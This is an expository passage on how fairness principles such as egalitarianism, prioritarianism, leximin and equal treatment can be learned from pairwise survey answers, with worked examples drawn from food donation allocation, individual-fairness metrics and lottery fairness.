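It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the running totals, because the researchers did not test a version without them. Random choice spread donations even more evenly without using any record of past donations. Part of the old imbalance arose because dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had served recently. An algorithm that considers every eligible organisation would correct some of that even if it ignored past donations.

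The linear scores also limit the kind of proportionality the algorithm can express. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which reuses 45 answers from each of 19 participants, represents every question by the differences between the two recipients' features. Such a model treats 60 donations received against 58 the same as 6 against 4, because the difference is two in both cases.

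Suppose that one organisation's greater need counts as much as two past donations in a participant's score, and the two organisations are otherwise alike. The score would split 12 donations seven to five, but 120 donations 61 to 59. A proportional rule that also split 12 donations seven to five would split 120 donations 70 to 50. The descriptions in the study covered at most 12 donations in three months, so the two rules may have differed little there. For larger totals, a score based on logarithms, like the one for divisor methods, would keep the ratio steady.

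Pairwise answers don't show which principle a participant held. Someone who favours the food pantry that has waited longest may want equal shares, or may want every pantry to have a regular supply. A model trained on the answers can reproduce the choice without information about the reason, as long as it is used in situations that resemble those in the survey.

### Rules that need a memory

A rule that follows such answers must keep a record of its decisions. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies how much that record must contain. In one example, two countries each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. Under one plan, the first country gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and the second country gets the rest. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. The totals are the same, but early doses may save lives, so many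 people will prefer the second plan. The two ways of dividing ten goods six to four also differed in timing.

Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish fairness at the end of a process from fairness at regular intervals, at every moment, or at chosen points, such as after every million doses. They prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough to track how everyone is doing only under two conditions. The measure of how people are doing must take a limited number of values, which rules out a count that can grow forever, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to work out the current value from the history.

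Following a fair sequence may need much less memory than judging every possible history. A rule that repeats a, b, a, b, a to maintain a 60–40 division only has to remember its place in a cycle of five. It needs the full totals if it might have to correct a large imbalance that somebody else caused.

The researchers also tested learning methods in simulations. In one, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, who are not always at the counter. In another, a bank tries to give two groups equal numbers of loans, a cruder aim than equal approval rates, while making a profit of at least 10%. In both, the best method took each real experience and calculated what would have followed if past allocations had been different, which allowed it to learn from many histories that had not occurred. Every method had access to the fairness score, so the simulations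 test how to follow a known principle, not how to discover one.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object to keeping full totals of each person's past benefits, because a learning algorithm must prepare for more possible situations as the totals grow. They propose multiplying each person's total by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, before adding the latest benefit. If a person can gain at most 1 unit at a time and γ is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10. In their experiments, an algorithm using discounted totals learned fair rules over long periods, and one using full totals failed.

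Fading memory also changes what counts as fair. In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is the only recipient for ten steps, and then Bob joins. If each step brings one unit, an egalitarian rule with a full memory gives Bob the next ten units so that he catches up. With γ at 0.9, Bob gets only the next five before Alice receives another. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that making Alice wait the full ten steps may be unfair to her, since Bob wasn't there when she received her earlier units, and they cite research showing that people give less weight to distant events.

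A full memory seems more appropriate if Bob was waiting all along and the rule passed him over. The totals are ten and zero whether Bob was waiting or has just joined, so a comparison that states only the totals can't show which situation the respondent has in mind. In the food donation records, 46 organisations joined during the five months. The survey could list an organisation's last donation as "never", which would fit both a newcomer and one that had been waiting for a year.

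## Egalitarianism: independence across persons and across cases

Egalitarians also need running totals to decide about good 37, and the survey designer has to choose whose totals to state. The designer can easily state what two food pantries have received, but listing the totals for several hundred others is much harder. Whether an egalitarian needs the longer list depends on how they rank distributions.

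### Five ways to rank distributions

A distribution is a list of benefits, so (3, 2) gives 3 units to person a and 2 to person b. All five rankings below assume a common scale for different people's benefits, and none depends on who gets which amount.

- The sum adds up the benefits, however unequal they are. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that it ranks (101, 0) above (50, 50).
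- The sum of a concave function converts each benefit before adding, using a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Going from 0 units to 1 then adds 1 to the total, but going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because it gives priority to benefits for people who have less.
- Maximin ranks distributions by the smallest benefit. This is the version of egalitarianism that Flanigan and Si use.
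- Leximin also starts with the smallest benefit, but if there is a tie it goes on to the second smallest, then the third, and so on.
- The Gini-type weighted sum puts the benefits in order from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight that falls along the line, and adds up the results. For three people the weights might be 5, 3 and 1. Dividing that total by 9 gives the average benefit times one minus the Gini index, the measure of inequality in the food donation study (on a scale from 0 to 1).

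### When an unaffected person matters

A ranking of distributions is separable across persons if it passes the following test. Each member of some group gets the same benefit in distribution u as in distribution v, and changing only that group's benefits, in any way but identically in both, produces u′ and v′. The ranking must then place u at least as high as v exactly when it places u′ at least as high as v′.

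The sum passes this test because an unaffected person, c, adds the same amount to both sides. The sum of square roots passes for the same reason.

Maximin is not separable across persons, because its ranking of two options can depend on someone whose benefit is the same in both. It prefers (3, 2) to (5, 1), because the smaller benefit is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. If a third person, c, gets 0 in both, the choice is between (3, 2, 0) and (5, 1, 0), and maximin is indifferent because the smallest benefit is 0 either way. Leximin still prefers the first, since after the tie at 0 it compares 2 with 1. Leximin is separable across persons because inserting the same number into both ordered lists can move the first difference by one place but can't change which list has the larger number there.

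The Gini-type ranking also fails, and its order of two options can reverse completely. One example uses weights of 5, 3 and 1 to compare 4 units each for a and b with 2 units for a and 8 for b.

| c has | Value of (4, 4) with c | Value of (2, 8) with c | Better distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 12 + 4 = 16 | 0 + 6 + 8 = 14 | (4, 4) |
| 10 | 20 + 12 + 10 = 42 | 10 + 24 + 10 = 44 | (2, 8) |

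Moving from (4, 4) to (2, 8) takes 2 units from a and gives 4 to b. When c is at the bottom, a's units have weight 3 and b's have weight 1, so the loss counts for 6 and the gain for 4. When c is at the top, the weights are 5 and 3, so the loss counts for 10 and the gain for 12.

This matters when comparisons include running totals. Suppose a has 2 units, b has 4, and the next good is worth 1 to a and 2 to b. A respondent with this Gini-type ranking would give the good to a if c has 0 and to b if c has 10. A survey that states only a's and b's totals therefore omits c's total, which this respondent needs. Someone who uses leximin or a sum of square roots doesn't need it, and can judge two pantries without a complete list of who else counts as a recipient.

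That is convenient for survey designers, but it isn't evidence that people's views are separable. Someone who objects to gaps between people may reasonably want to know how a and b compare with everyone else. Endriss warns that the condition is more demanding than it looks and that we may not always want to impose it.

### When totals build up over cases

Separability across cases is a different test, because the background rule can change what a and b themselves have. Suppose benefits add up across all the goods, and the next good is worth 2 to a and 1 to b. The table shows who should get it under two background rules, with the values of the recommended choice and the alternative in brackets.

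| Ranking | Separable across persons? | Other goods give a 8 and b 1 | Other goods give a 1 and b 8 | Separable across cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | a (11 to 10) | a (11 to 10) | Yes |
| Sum of square roots | Yes | b (4.24 to 4.16) | a (4.56 to 4.00) | No |
| Maximin | No | b (2 to 1) | a (3 to 1) | No |
| Leximin | Yes | b | a | No |
| Gini-type (weights 3 and 1 for two people) | No | b (14 to 13) | a (17 to 12) | No |

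Only the sum passes both tests. Prioritarianism and leximin pass the first because their rankings don't depend on bystanders, but they fail the second because their rankings depend on how much a and b already have.

A person can also pass the second test and fail the first, for example by applying maximin within each case and adding up the results over all cases. When dividing a food donation, this person may be swayed by what a third pantry gets from it, but never by what happened to other donations. The workers who evened out only the tokens on offer did something similar.

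The two tests give more similar results if nobody appears in more than one case, as when each patient competes for only one kidney. The other decisions then affect only people outside the case, so the prioritarian ranking becomes separable across cases. A score model can learn this ranking, provided the survey includes how badly off each patient is. Maximin still fails, because a maximin respondent is indifferent between the two patients whenever someone elsewhere is worse off than either would be without the kidney. If respondents care about groups of patients, the groups' totals still build up over cases, even though no individual's do.

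Where people's totals build up across cases, any principle that treats people alike and is separable across cases must ignore inequality. If a principle treats a and b alike, giving them (0, 2) in one case is as good as giving them (2, 0). Suppose the other cases give 1 unit to a and 3 to b. If those cases can't affect the comparison, the totals (1, 5) and (3, 3) must be equally good too.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove a general theorem of this kind by adapting an argument of John Milnor's. They imagine a planner who can compare how much different people gain but not how well off they are. The planner's method must rank at least three options, whatever people's benefits from them may be, and must satisfy three conditions:

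- Strong Pareto: an option is better if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's positions makes no difference.
- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on people's benefits from those two.

The sum is the only method that satisfies all three. Much like this planner, a respondent in a local comparison can see what a and b would gain from a good but not how much each already has.

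### Debreu and Gorman on additive rankings

If a ranking is separable across persons, we can usually write it as a sum. Gérard Debreu proved this in 1960 for rankings with four properties:

- the ranking is separable for every group of people;
- it is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in benefits never make a strict preference jump to its opposite;
- benefits can take any value within a range;
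- at least three people's benefits affect the ranking.

There are then functions g₁, g₂ and so on, one for each person, such that the better distribution is the one with the higher total

g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂) + … + gₙ(uₙ)

The functions are unique apart from a common change of scale and a shift in each one's zero point. If the ranking treats people alike, the same function g can be used for everyone. If more benefit is always better, g is increasing. If moving units from a richer person to a poorer one never makes things worse, as long as the richer person doesn't end up with less than the poorer one, g is concave. The only rankings left are the plain sum and the prioritarian ones.

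Terence Gorman showed in 1968 that when two separable groups overlap, their shared members also form a separable group, as do the two groups combined and the members who belong to only one of them. For a hundred people who all matter to the ranking, a learner therefore needs to check only 99 overlapping pairs (the first and second person, the second and third, and so on) instead of more than 10^30 groups.

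The requirement of three people is essential because, with only two, separability means only that the ranking of a's possible benefits doesn't depend on what b has, and vice versa. The Gini-type ranking with weights of 3 and 1 meets this condition because more is always better for either person, but no additive formula reproduces it. A survey that only ever describes two people therefore can't test whether a respondent's view is separable in Debreu's sense.

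Leximin has no additive formula either, but in its case the reason is that it isn't continuous. It prefers (1.001, 2) to (1, 100), and would still do so however close to 1 the 1.001 became, as long as it stayed above 1. At exactly 1 the preference reverses, because (1, 100) is better than (1, 2).

The jump disappears when benefits come in whole units. For fewer than ten people, adding up individual scores of −10^(−u), where u is a person's benefit, gives the leximin ranking. The distribution (3, 2, 0) scores −1.011 and (5, 1, 0) scores −1.10001, so the first is better, as leximin requires. One extra unit for a worse-off person outweighs any gains to everyone better off than them. In this setting leximin is an extreme form of prioritarianism.

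### Hammond's condition and leximin

In 1976 Peter Hammond proposed an equity condition for conflicts between two people. Suppose a is worse off than b under both options, a does better under the first and b under the second, and nobody else is affected. Hammond's condition ranks the first option at least as high, no matter how little a gains or how much b loses. For example, it ranks (2, 3) at least as high as (1, 100).

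d’Aspremont and Gevers use a stricter version, in which the first option is definitely better. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) notes that they called it an "extremist equity axiom". Together with strong Pareto, anonymity and independence, it singles out leximin. The theorem assumes neither continuity nor separability across persons, although leximin turns out to be separable.

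The condition is about two people, but by applying it repeatedly we can settle conflicts among many. Start from (1, 100, 100).

1. Raise a from 1 to 1.5 and lower b from 100 to 3. The result, (1.5, 3, 100), is better because a was the worse off of the two throughout.
2. Raise a from 1.5 to 2 and lower c from 100 to 3. The result, (2, 3, 3), is better again for the same reason.

So (2, 3, 3) is better than (1, 100, 100), even though two people lose 97 units each and the third gains only one. With smaller steps, the argument works for any number of people who lose. Someone who finds the condition attractive for two people may well reconsider it after seeing this result.

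d’Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without assuming that the worse-off person should win. They replace the equity condition with separability across persons and a requirement that only the order of benefit levels matters, not the size of the differences. The ranking must then side with the worse-off person in every such conflict or with the better-off person in every one. Ruling out leximax, which starts from the best-off person, leaves leximin.

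The weaker, original version of Hammond's condition also allows maximin. If we combine it with anonymity and continuity, and require only that an option be better when everybody gains, we get maximin. An egalitarian who wants to help the worst-off however much others lose must therefore choose between continuity, which leads to maximin, and separability, which leads to leximin.

A learner could test Hammond's condition by stating two people's levels and asking whether to help the worse-off one as the loss to the better-off one grows. But no finite series of questions can establish that a respondent would accept a loss of any size, because a prioritarian with a steep enough function would give the same answers.

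### Learning from whole distributions

In the example with two equal goods, local comparisons didn't reflect egalitarianism at all. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies data that doesn't have this problem. Each data point consists of two complete lists of benefits, with one number for each of d people, and a record of which list a policy maker preferred. If the numbers are totals over all cases, these are rule-level comparisons in the terms used here. The goal is to learn how the policy maker weighs people's benefits against each other. One of the paper's examples is a public health official who closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, which helped medically vulnerable people but hurt students and parents.

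They assume that the policy maker uses a weighted power mean:

M(u) = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p)

The benefits are positive, and the weights w, which add up to 1, set how much each person counts. The number p sets how much inequality matters. At p = 1 the formula is the weighted average, which ranks distributions the same way as the sum when the weights are equal. As p falls, people with less count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes a weighted product, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the smallest benefit, as in maximin. When p is above 1, the formula favours inequality.

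One or two answers can narrow down p. With equal weights, (2, 8) is better than (4, 4) if p is above 0 and worse if p is below 0. (5, 1) is better than (3, 2) only if p is above about 0.3. A respondent who prefers (2, 8) in the first pair and (3, 2) in the second must have a p between 0 and about 0.3.

With more people, the verdict on a single pair can switch back and forth as p rises, up to 2d − 1 times for d people. Pardeshi and colleagues give an example with six people and five switches. Because the number of switches is limited, the family can produce at most (2d − 1)m + 1 patterns of answers to m questions when the weights are known. With 18 people and nine questions, that is at most 316 of the 512 possible patterns of yes-or-no answers. Because the family can't fit every possible set of answers, a good fit on past answers is evidence about future ones.

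The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy depends on the information the learner starts with. The table shows how the upper bounds on this number grow with d. In the last row, κ is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible benefit to the smallest, and τ_max is the highest allowed value of τ, which measures how consistently the policy maker answers.

| Data | Known weights | Unknown weights |
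|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without errors | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons with a share ρ of answers flipped at random | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Comparisons with more errors on close calls | τ_max²κ², whatever d is | τ_max²κ² × d log d |

The bound is about 1.6 times as high as without errors if 10% of answers are wrong, and 25 times as high if 40% are wrong. The last row uses a version of Bradley–Terry in which the odds of preferring u to v are (M(u)/M(v))^τ. At p = 1 and τ = 10, the policy maker picks (2, 8) over (4, 4) about 90% of the time. The rows measure accuracy differently, so the last bound doesn't mean that noise makes learning easier.

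These guarantees cover how well a learner predicts answers to new questions from the same source, not how accurately it estimates p. If the policy maker has only compared options that hardly differ in inequality, the learner could predict the next choice well and still have a poor estimate of how egalitarian the policy maker is.

### The experiments

Pardeshi and colleagues tested a learning method on data from Lee and colleagues' food donation project. They used scoring models for 18 stakeholders, treating each model's score for a recipient organisation as that stakeholder's benefit. They chose a true p of −1.62 and random weights, and simulated noisy comparisons by pairing each organisation with ten others. The learner tried 71 values of p from −3.5 to 3.5 and searched for the best weights at each one, which took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

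More comparisons brought the learned weights closer to the true ones and made the learner more accurate on test questions without noise. Its estimate of p varied more than in a separate experiment that used numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The researchers suggest that changes in p affect the fit less when p is negative, and a further simulation with p at 1.62 gave steadier estimates. Negative values are the more egalitarian ones, so p may be harder to estimate for egalitarians.

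In another simulation, with invented benefits between 1 and 1,000 and a true p of 0.9, only 71% of the training answers were correct on average. The learner still got more than 93% of noise-free test questions right when it was given the weights. Without them, accuracy fell as the number of people grew.

The experiments simulated policy makers' answers with a power mean, so they show that the method can recover a ranking of the assumed kind, but not that real people have one. The benefits were stakeholders' scores for the recipient of a single donation, so an egalitarian power mean would tend to rank a recipient lower if some stakeholders strongly opposed it. It wouldn't prevent one food pantry from getting most of the donations unless the stakeholders' scores took past donations into account. To measure preferences about how donations are spread across pantries, a survey would have to have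 people compare lists of what each pantry receives over many donations.

### Rankings outside the family

For any finite p and fixed weights, the power mean ranks distributions the same way as a sum with one term per person, so it is separable across persons. For example, at p = 1/2 with equal weights, it gives the same ranking as the sum of square roots.

The Gini-type ranking lies outside the family. A respondent with weights of 5, 3 and 1 prefers (4, 4, 1) to (2, 8, 1), but prefers (2, 8, 10) to (4, 4, 10). No finite p can reproduce both answers, whatever the weights, because c's benefit is the same within each pair and so cannot affect which option ranks higher. The two limits also fail. Maximin prefers (4, 4, 10) in the second pair because its smallest benefit is 4 rather than 2, and ranking by the largest benefit favors (2, 8, 1) in the first.

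Pardeshi and colleagues defend the power means with a set of reasonable axioms that includes monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance. The Gini-type ranking satisfies those three but not separability across persons, so anyone who doubts that condition also has reason to doubt the power means. Pardeshi and colleagues list the extension to broader families as future work.

A Gini-type ranking isn't especially difficult to learn. It scores each outcome by sorting the benefits from lowest to highest and taking a weighted sum, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ starting from the worst-off person. Each answer therefore puts a simple limit on the weights. The preference for (4, 4, 1) over (2, 8, 1) implies that w₂ is more than twice w₃, and the preference for (2, 8, 10) over (4, 4, 10) implies that w₁ is less than twice w₂.

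*A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) had already presented a method for estimating weights of this kind from a decision maker's observed choices, and compared it with methods that use pairwise comparisons. It deals with risk aversion, but the mathematics is the same. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) combines people's utilities using a Gini-type ranking, with a single parameter that moves it between the average and maximin. The paper describes this as much simpler than choosing among all possible rankings.

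More recent work also shows why a learner has to assume some family. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) considers two people who judge options by d objectives, and assumes only that more of an objective never makes an option worse. The information needed to find the option with the highest combined value can then grow exponentially with d. The paper therefore assumes linear utilities. A linear utility is a weighted sum, so if the objectives were different people's benefits, this assumption would exclude every egalitarian ranking.

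Other recent papers, including *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), consider inequality among the respondents themselves. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, questions only slightly richer than pairwise comparisons, such as which of three options is best, can make many more welfare objectives learnable.

Before choosing a family of welfare functions, a survey designer could ask each respondent to compare (4, 4) with (2, 8) twice, once with a third person at 1 and once with that person at 10. If many respondents change their answer, and do so more often than when they see the same question twice, power means are the wrong family for them.

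## Equal treatment: comparing two cases, and the place of lotteries

An egalitarian can judge a rule from a list of what each person ends up with, but judging equal treatment also requires knowing whose cases were alike. A survey about equal treatment therefore has to show the respondent at least two cases at once.

### Wrongs that a single case doesn't show

Joel Feinberg's "Noncomparative Justice" (1974) distinguishes two kinds of injustice. An injustice is noncomparative when what a person is due depends only on facts about that person. A court that convicts an innocent defendant commits this kind of injustice, however it treats other defendants. An injustice is comparative when it depends on how other people are treated. If a teacher gives an A and a C to two equally good essays, the student with the C has a complaint even if C is a defensible grade.

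Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, retell a remark that distinguishes injustice from unfairness. After the campus protests at Columbia University in the 1960s, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly. They hit him without provocation, but they did the same to everyone else.

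A local comparison can bring out a noncomparative view, since the relevant facts are in the file, but the respondent needs a second file for a comparative complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, following a general rule ensures that relevantly similar cases get the same treatment. A fixed decision rule can therefore help, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a developer deletes religion from the files for goods 37 and 38, the two files become identical, and any fixed rule that uses only the files will give both goods to the same person. But deletion isn't enough if another entry, such as an address, reveals the religion, and it doesn't help with cases that are similar but not identical.

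### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition that covers similar cases as well as identical ones. It is now known as individual fairness:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and the rule M gives them the outcome probabilities Mx and My. D measures how far apart those probabilities are. The metric d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. When the only outcomes are yes and no, D is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. If d is 0.1 for two loan applicants and a bank approves one with a probability of 70%, it must approve the other with a probability between 60% and 80%.

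The condition severely restricts rules that don't use chance. Suppose 101 applicants are ordered by creditworthiness, each 0.01 from the next. Without chance, D can only be 0 or 1, so neighbours must get the same answer, which means all 101 applicants must. With chance, the probability of approval can rise from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point.

Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would supply the metric and keep it open to public debate. They say that justifying the metric's availability is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. The metric also leaves most of the decision open. An advertiser seeking customers with good credit and one seeking customers with poor credit can both comply, as can any rule that gives everyone the same chances.

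### Asking about two people together

Researchers can ask whether two particular people should get the same treatment instead of asking for a metric. Local comparisons involving two equal goods and two people whose files differ only in one person's religion may not distinguish between a believer in equal treatment, an egalitarian, and someone who cares about neither principle. But if researchers ask whether both goods should go to the same person, the believer in equal treatment will say yes, the egalitarian will say no, and the third respondent will have no preference.

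Jung and colleagues built a full method on questions of this kind. It has four steps.

1. A respondent looks at two people, A and B, and chooses one of four answers: the rule must treat them the same, it must treat A at least as well as B, it must treat B at least as well as A, or it may treat them in any way.
2. The answers become constraints on the chance of a favourable outcome. "A at least as well as B" means that A's chance may not be lower than B's. "The same" imposes this constraint in both directions.
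3. The designer allows some slack. Suppose a tennis umpire should treat A at least as well as B, but lets A off 50% of the time and B 80%. If the designer tolerates gaps of up to 10 percentage points (a setting called γ), the excess is 20 points. A second setting, η, caps the average excess, giving more weight to constraints that more respondents share.
4. An algorithm looks for the most accurate rule within these limits. It repeatedly raises the penalties on violated constraints and finds the best rule under the new penalties. The final rule chooses at random among the rules from all the rounds.

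The answers don't have to fit any metric or even agree with each other. Jung and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a rule's violations among new people will be close to those among the people in the sample.

They tried the method with 43 undergraduates and the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica gathered on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and severity of crime, but not whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. The students said only whether the two defendants should get the same prediction, so the study didn't use the one-sided answers.

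Without any constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the time. Under the students' constraints, the highest error rate was 50%, no better than guessing. The loss of accuracy varied widely between students. For some, making the model fairer reduced accuracy as much as replacing some of its predictions with random ones. For others, removing much of the unfairness increased errors only slightly. Students who chose more constraints generally caused more errors, with a correlation of 0.69, but the number of constraints left much of the variation unexplained. Among students who chose about 16 constraints, the error rate still varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

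Together, the students chose 1,432 constraints. The model could reach its best accuracy while violating the average constraint by roughly 25%, which Jung and colleagues interpret as about a quarter of the constraints causing all the difficulty. The students had no stake in the decisions, and the researchers measured the results on the same records used to fit the models. They present the study as a demonstration, not as advice about COMPAS.

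Even perfect answers to such questions wouldn't determine which treatment both people should get. A rule that predicts a new arrest for every defendant satisfies all the students' constraints, as does one that predicts it for nobody. Jung and colleagues' algorithm uses arrest records to make this choice, because it looks for the most accurate rule. No such record exists for good 37. A designer could instead use two-case questions to learn that goods 37 and 38 should go to the same person, and local comparisons to learn whether that person should be a or b.

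The answers also don't show how much benefit a respondent would give up for equal treatment. The designer sets γ and η, although the trade-off is a question of values. Researchers could measure it directly with a survey. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to religion, good 37 would help person a slightly more and good 38 would help person b slightly more. The respondent could choose between giving both goods to a and giving each good to the person it would help more. By increasing the benefit lost when both go to a, researchers could find the point at which the respondent stops treating the two cases alike.

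### Graphs and triplets

People can't compare every pair in a large population, so a learner has to generalise from a sample. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) records the judgements as a fairness graph, in which a line connects two people if they were judged equally deserving. The method then gives each person a new set of numbers, designed to be close for people with similar records and for people connected in the graph. Any ordinary prediction method can use these numbers, and the learner needs no further judgements for new people.

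Some pairs are hard to judge because the two people belong to different groups. Lahoti and colleagues give the example of hiring researchers. Successful specialists in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful specialists in machine learning, so comparing raw counts is misleading. They propose ranking people within each field and connecting those at the same level, such as the top tenth of one field with the top tenth of the other.

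This solution builds in a strong assumption. If a rule treats connected people identically, and every level contains the same fraction of each field, both fields will have the same success rate. That may be the right result, but it comes from how the designer drew the graph, and no respondent compared a programming-language researcher with a machine-learning researcher.

Another approach is to ask which of two people a third person resembles more. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a metric from such triplet questions. They assume that the chance of an expert judging person i to be closer to j than to k is

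1 / (1 + exp(−(d(i,k)² − d(i,j)²)))

If the squared distances are 1 to j and 2 to k, the expert picks j about 73% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but each number now describes a pair of people instead of an output. Bradley–Terry can therefore help researchers learn about equal treatment, as long as the questions are about similarity between people.

The metric combines differences in people's features, and the algorithm estimates how much each difference and combination of differences should count. It starts with a rough estimate of the distances and improves it step by step. Olson and colleagues prove that, once the algorithm has run long enough, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of people.

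They tested the method on invented data and on real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. In the main experiments, a classifier trained with the learned metric was almost equally fair when judged by the true metric, with differences of 0.14% to 0.60%. But the researchers chose the "true" metric at random, and a computer generated all the answers. For 120 people there are about 1.7 million possible triplets by the paper's definition, and the algorithm received answers for roughly half of them, which is more than any panel of experts could provide.

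The scale of the learned distances may also be wrong, because the formula assumes a fixed level of noise and experts may vary in consistency. A very consistent expert gives the same answers as a less consistent one who sees larger distances, just as β could not be separated from the strength of a preference in local comparisons. Doubling every distance in the individual fairness condition doubles the permitted difference in treatment, so a wrong estimate of an expert's consistency could make the rule too strict or too lax. A few numerical questions about how far apart two people are could set the scale, though experts find those harder to answer.

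### Fair parts and an unfair whole

People may also approve of every component of a system and still object to the result. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) illustrates this with a website that can show each visitor only one advertisement. A grocery delivery service and an employer both want the space, and the grocery service wins if both bid for the same visitor.

Suppose two visitors are equally qualified for the job, but one has just had a baby and is much more likely to want groceries delivered. The probabilities in this table are invented.

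| | New parent | Other visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery service bids | 80% | 20% |
| Employer bids | 50% | 50% |
| Visitor sees the job advertisement | 20% × 50% = 10% | 80% × 50% = 40% |

The employer treats the two visitors identically and the grocery service has a good reason to treat them differently, but the new parent is only a quarter as likely to see the job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this problem can arise under any rule for settling clashes, not just one that lets the grocery service win. Whatever rule the website uses, some pair of advertisers who are each fair on their own will produce an unfair result, provided that neither task treats everyone as identical.

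Their remedy is to pick an advertiser at random before looking at the visitor, and then let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. With a fair coin, both visitors see the job advertisement 25% of the time. But the space stays empty more often. For the new parent, the chance of seeing no advertisement rises from 10% to 35%.

The same problem arises when several fair institutions make the same kind of decision. If two students differ by 0.1, a college may admit one with 20% probability and the other with 10%. If both apply to two such colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 36% and 19%, a gap of 17 percentage points. At higher rates, the gap can shrink. If their chances at each college are 90% and 80%, their chances of at least one offer are 99% and 96%.

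A quota can also force unequal treatment. Suppose there are ten places for five people in one group and 25 in another, and half the places must go to each group. If each person in the small group has five equally qualified counterparts in the large one, everyone in the small group gets a place, but only a fifth of the large group does. A respondent who wants both equal treatment and this quota must compromise on one.

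A survey about only the employer's bids would not reveal the problem in the advertising example. Respondents would have to be asked whether the two visitors should have the same chance of seeing the job advertisement, and that chance also depends on the grocery service. So even a question about two people may need to specify what other systems are doing.

### One good and two equal claims

Suppose two patients have exactly equal claims to one kidney. Individual fairness requires a rule to give them the same chance of receiving it. A rule that doesn't use randomness can do this only by giving the kidney to neither. A coin toss gives each patient the same chance, and one of them gets the kidney.

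Many people find the toss better than choosing one of the patients, but this preference conflicts with a standard theory of rational choice. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society both rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society may reasonably violate the independence axiom for lotteries, on which expected utility depends.

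Let A mean that patient a gets the kidney for certain, and B that patient b does. The conflict takes three steps.

1. The claims are equal, so society is indifferent between A and B.
2. Mix each of them half and half with B. A mixed with B is a fair coin toss, while B mixed with B is still just B.
3. By the independence axiom, the mixtures must be equally good. So the toss is no better than B, and by the same reasoning no better than A.

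Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives b a fair chance. A weighted sum of utilities cannot capture this advantage, and neither can a more egalitarian ranking of the final outcomes. This is because after the toss, one patient has the kidney and the other has nothing, just as if a doctor had chosen.

Applying the egalitarian ranking to people's chances does help. Let p be a's chance of getting the kidney. If we add the square roots of the two patients' chances, the total is √p + √(1 − p), which is about 1.41 for a fair toss and 1 for either certain outcome. If we instead add the square roots of the final benefits and then average over the toss, the result is 1 whatever p is. Economists call the first approach ex ante, because we judge the situation before the draw, and the second ex post.

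### Putting the toss into the outcome

Another reply is to keep the axiom but describe the outcomes differently. The philosopher John Broome argued that if b's unfair treatment matters, the description of the outcome should include it. "The kidney goes to a after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the kidney goes to a because a doctor picked a." The toss no longer mixes the two original outcomes, so someone can prefer it without violating the axiom.

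In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son objects that she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance. Machina used the example to show that someone can violate the independence axiom and still stick to a plan, provided that past risks continue to count. Broome would instead treat those risks as part of the outcome.

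Critics worry that redescription makes the axiom empty, since a theorist could explain away any violation by finding another difference between outcomes. Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. That seems reasonable for the kidney case, but it means we must decide whether fairness matters before we can apply the axiom.

For a survey designer, the dispute matters less than which answers the survey offers. Someone who strongly prefers a toss and someone who thinks a toss is pointless may both be indifferent between A and B. If the survey offers only those two options, both will choose A about half the time, whatever value they put on a toss. From their choices, a learner would infer only a tie, and a rule that always broke ties in the same direction would give the person who wants a toss the opposite of what they wanted.

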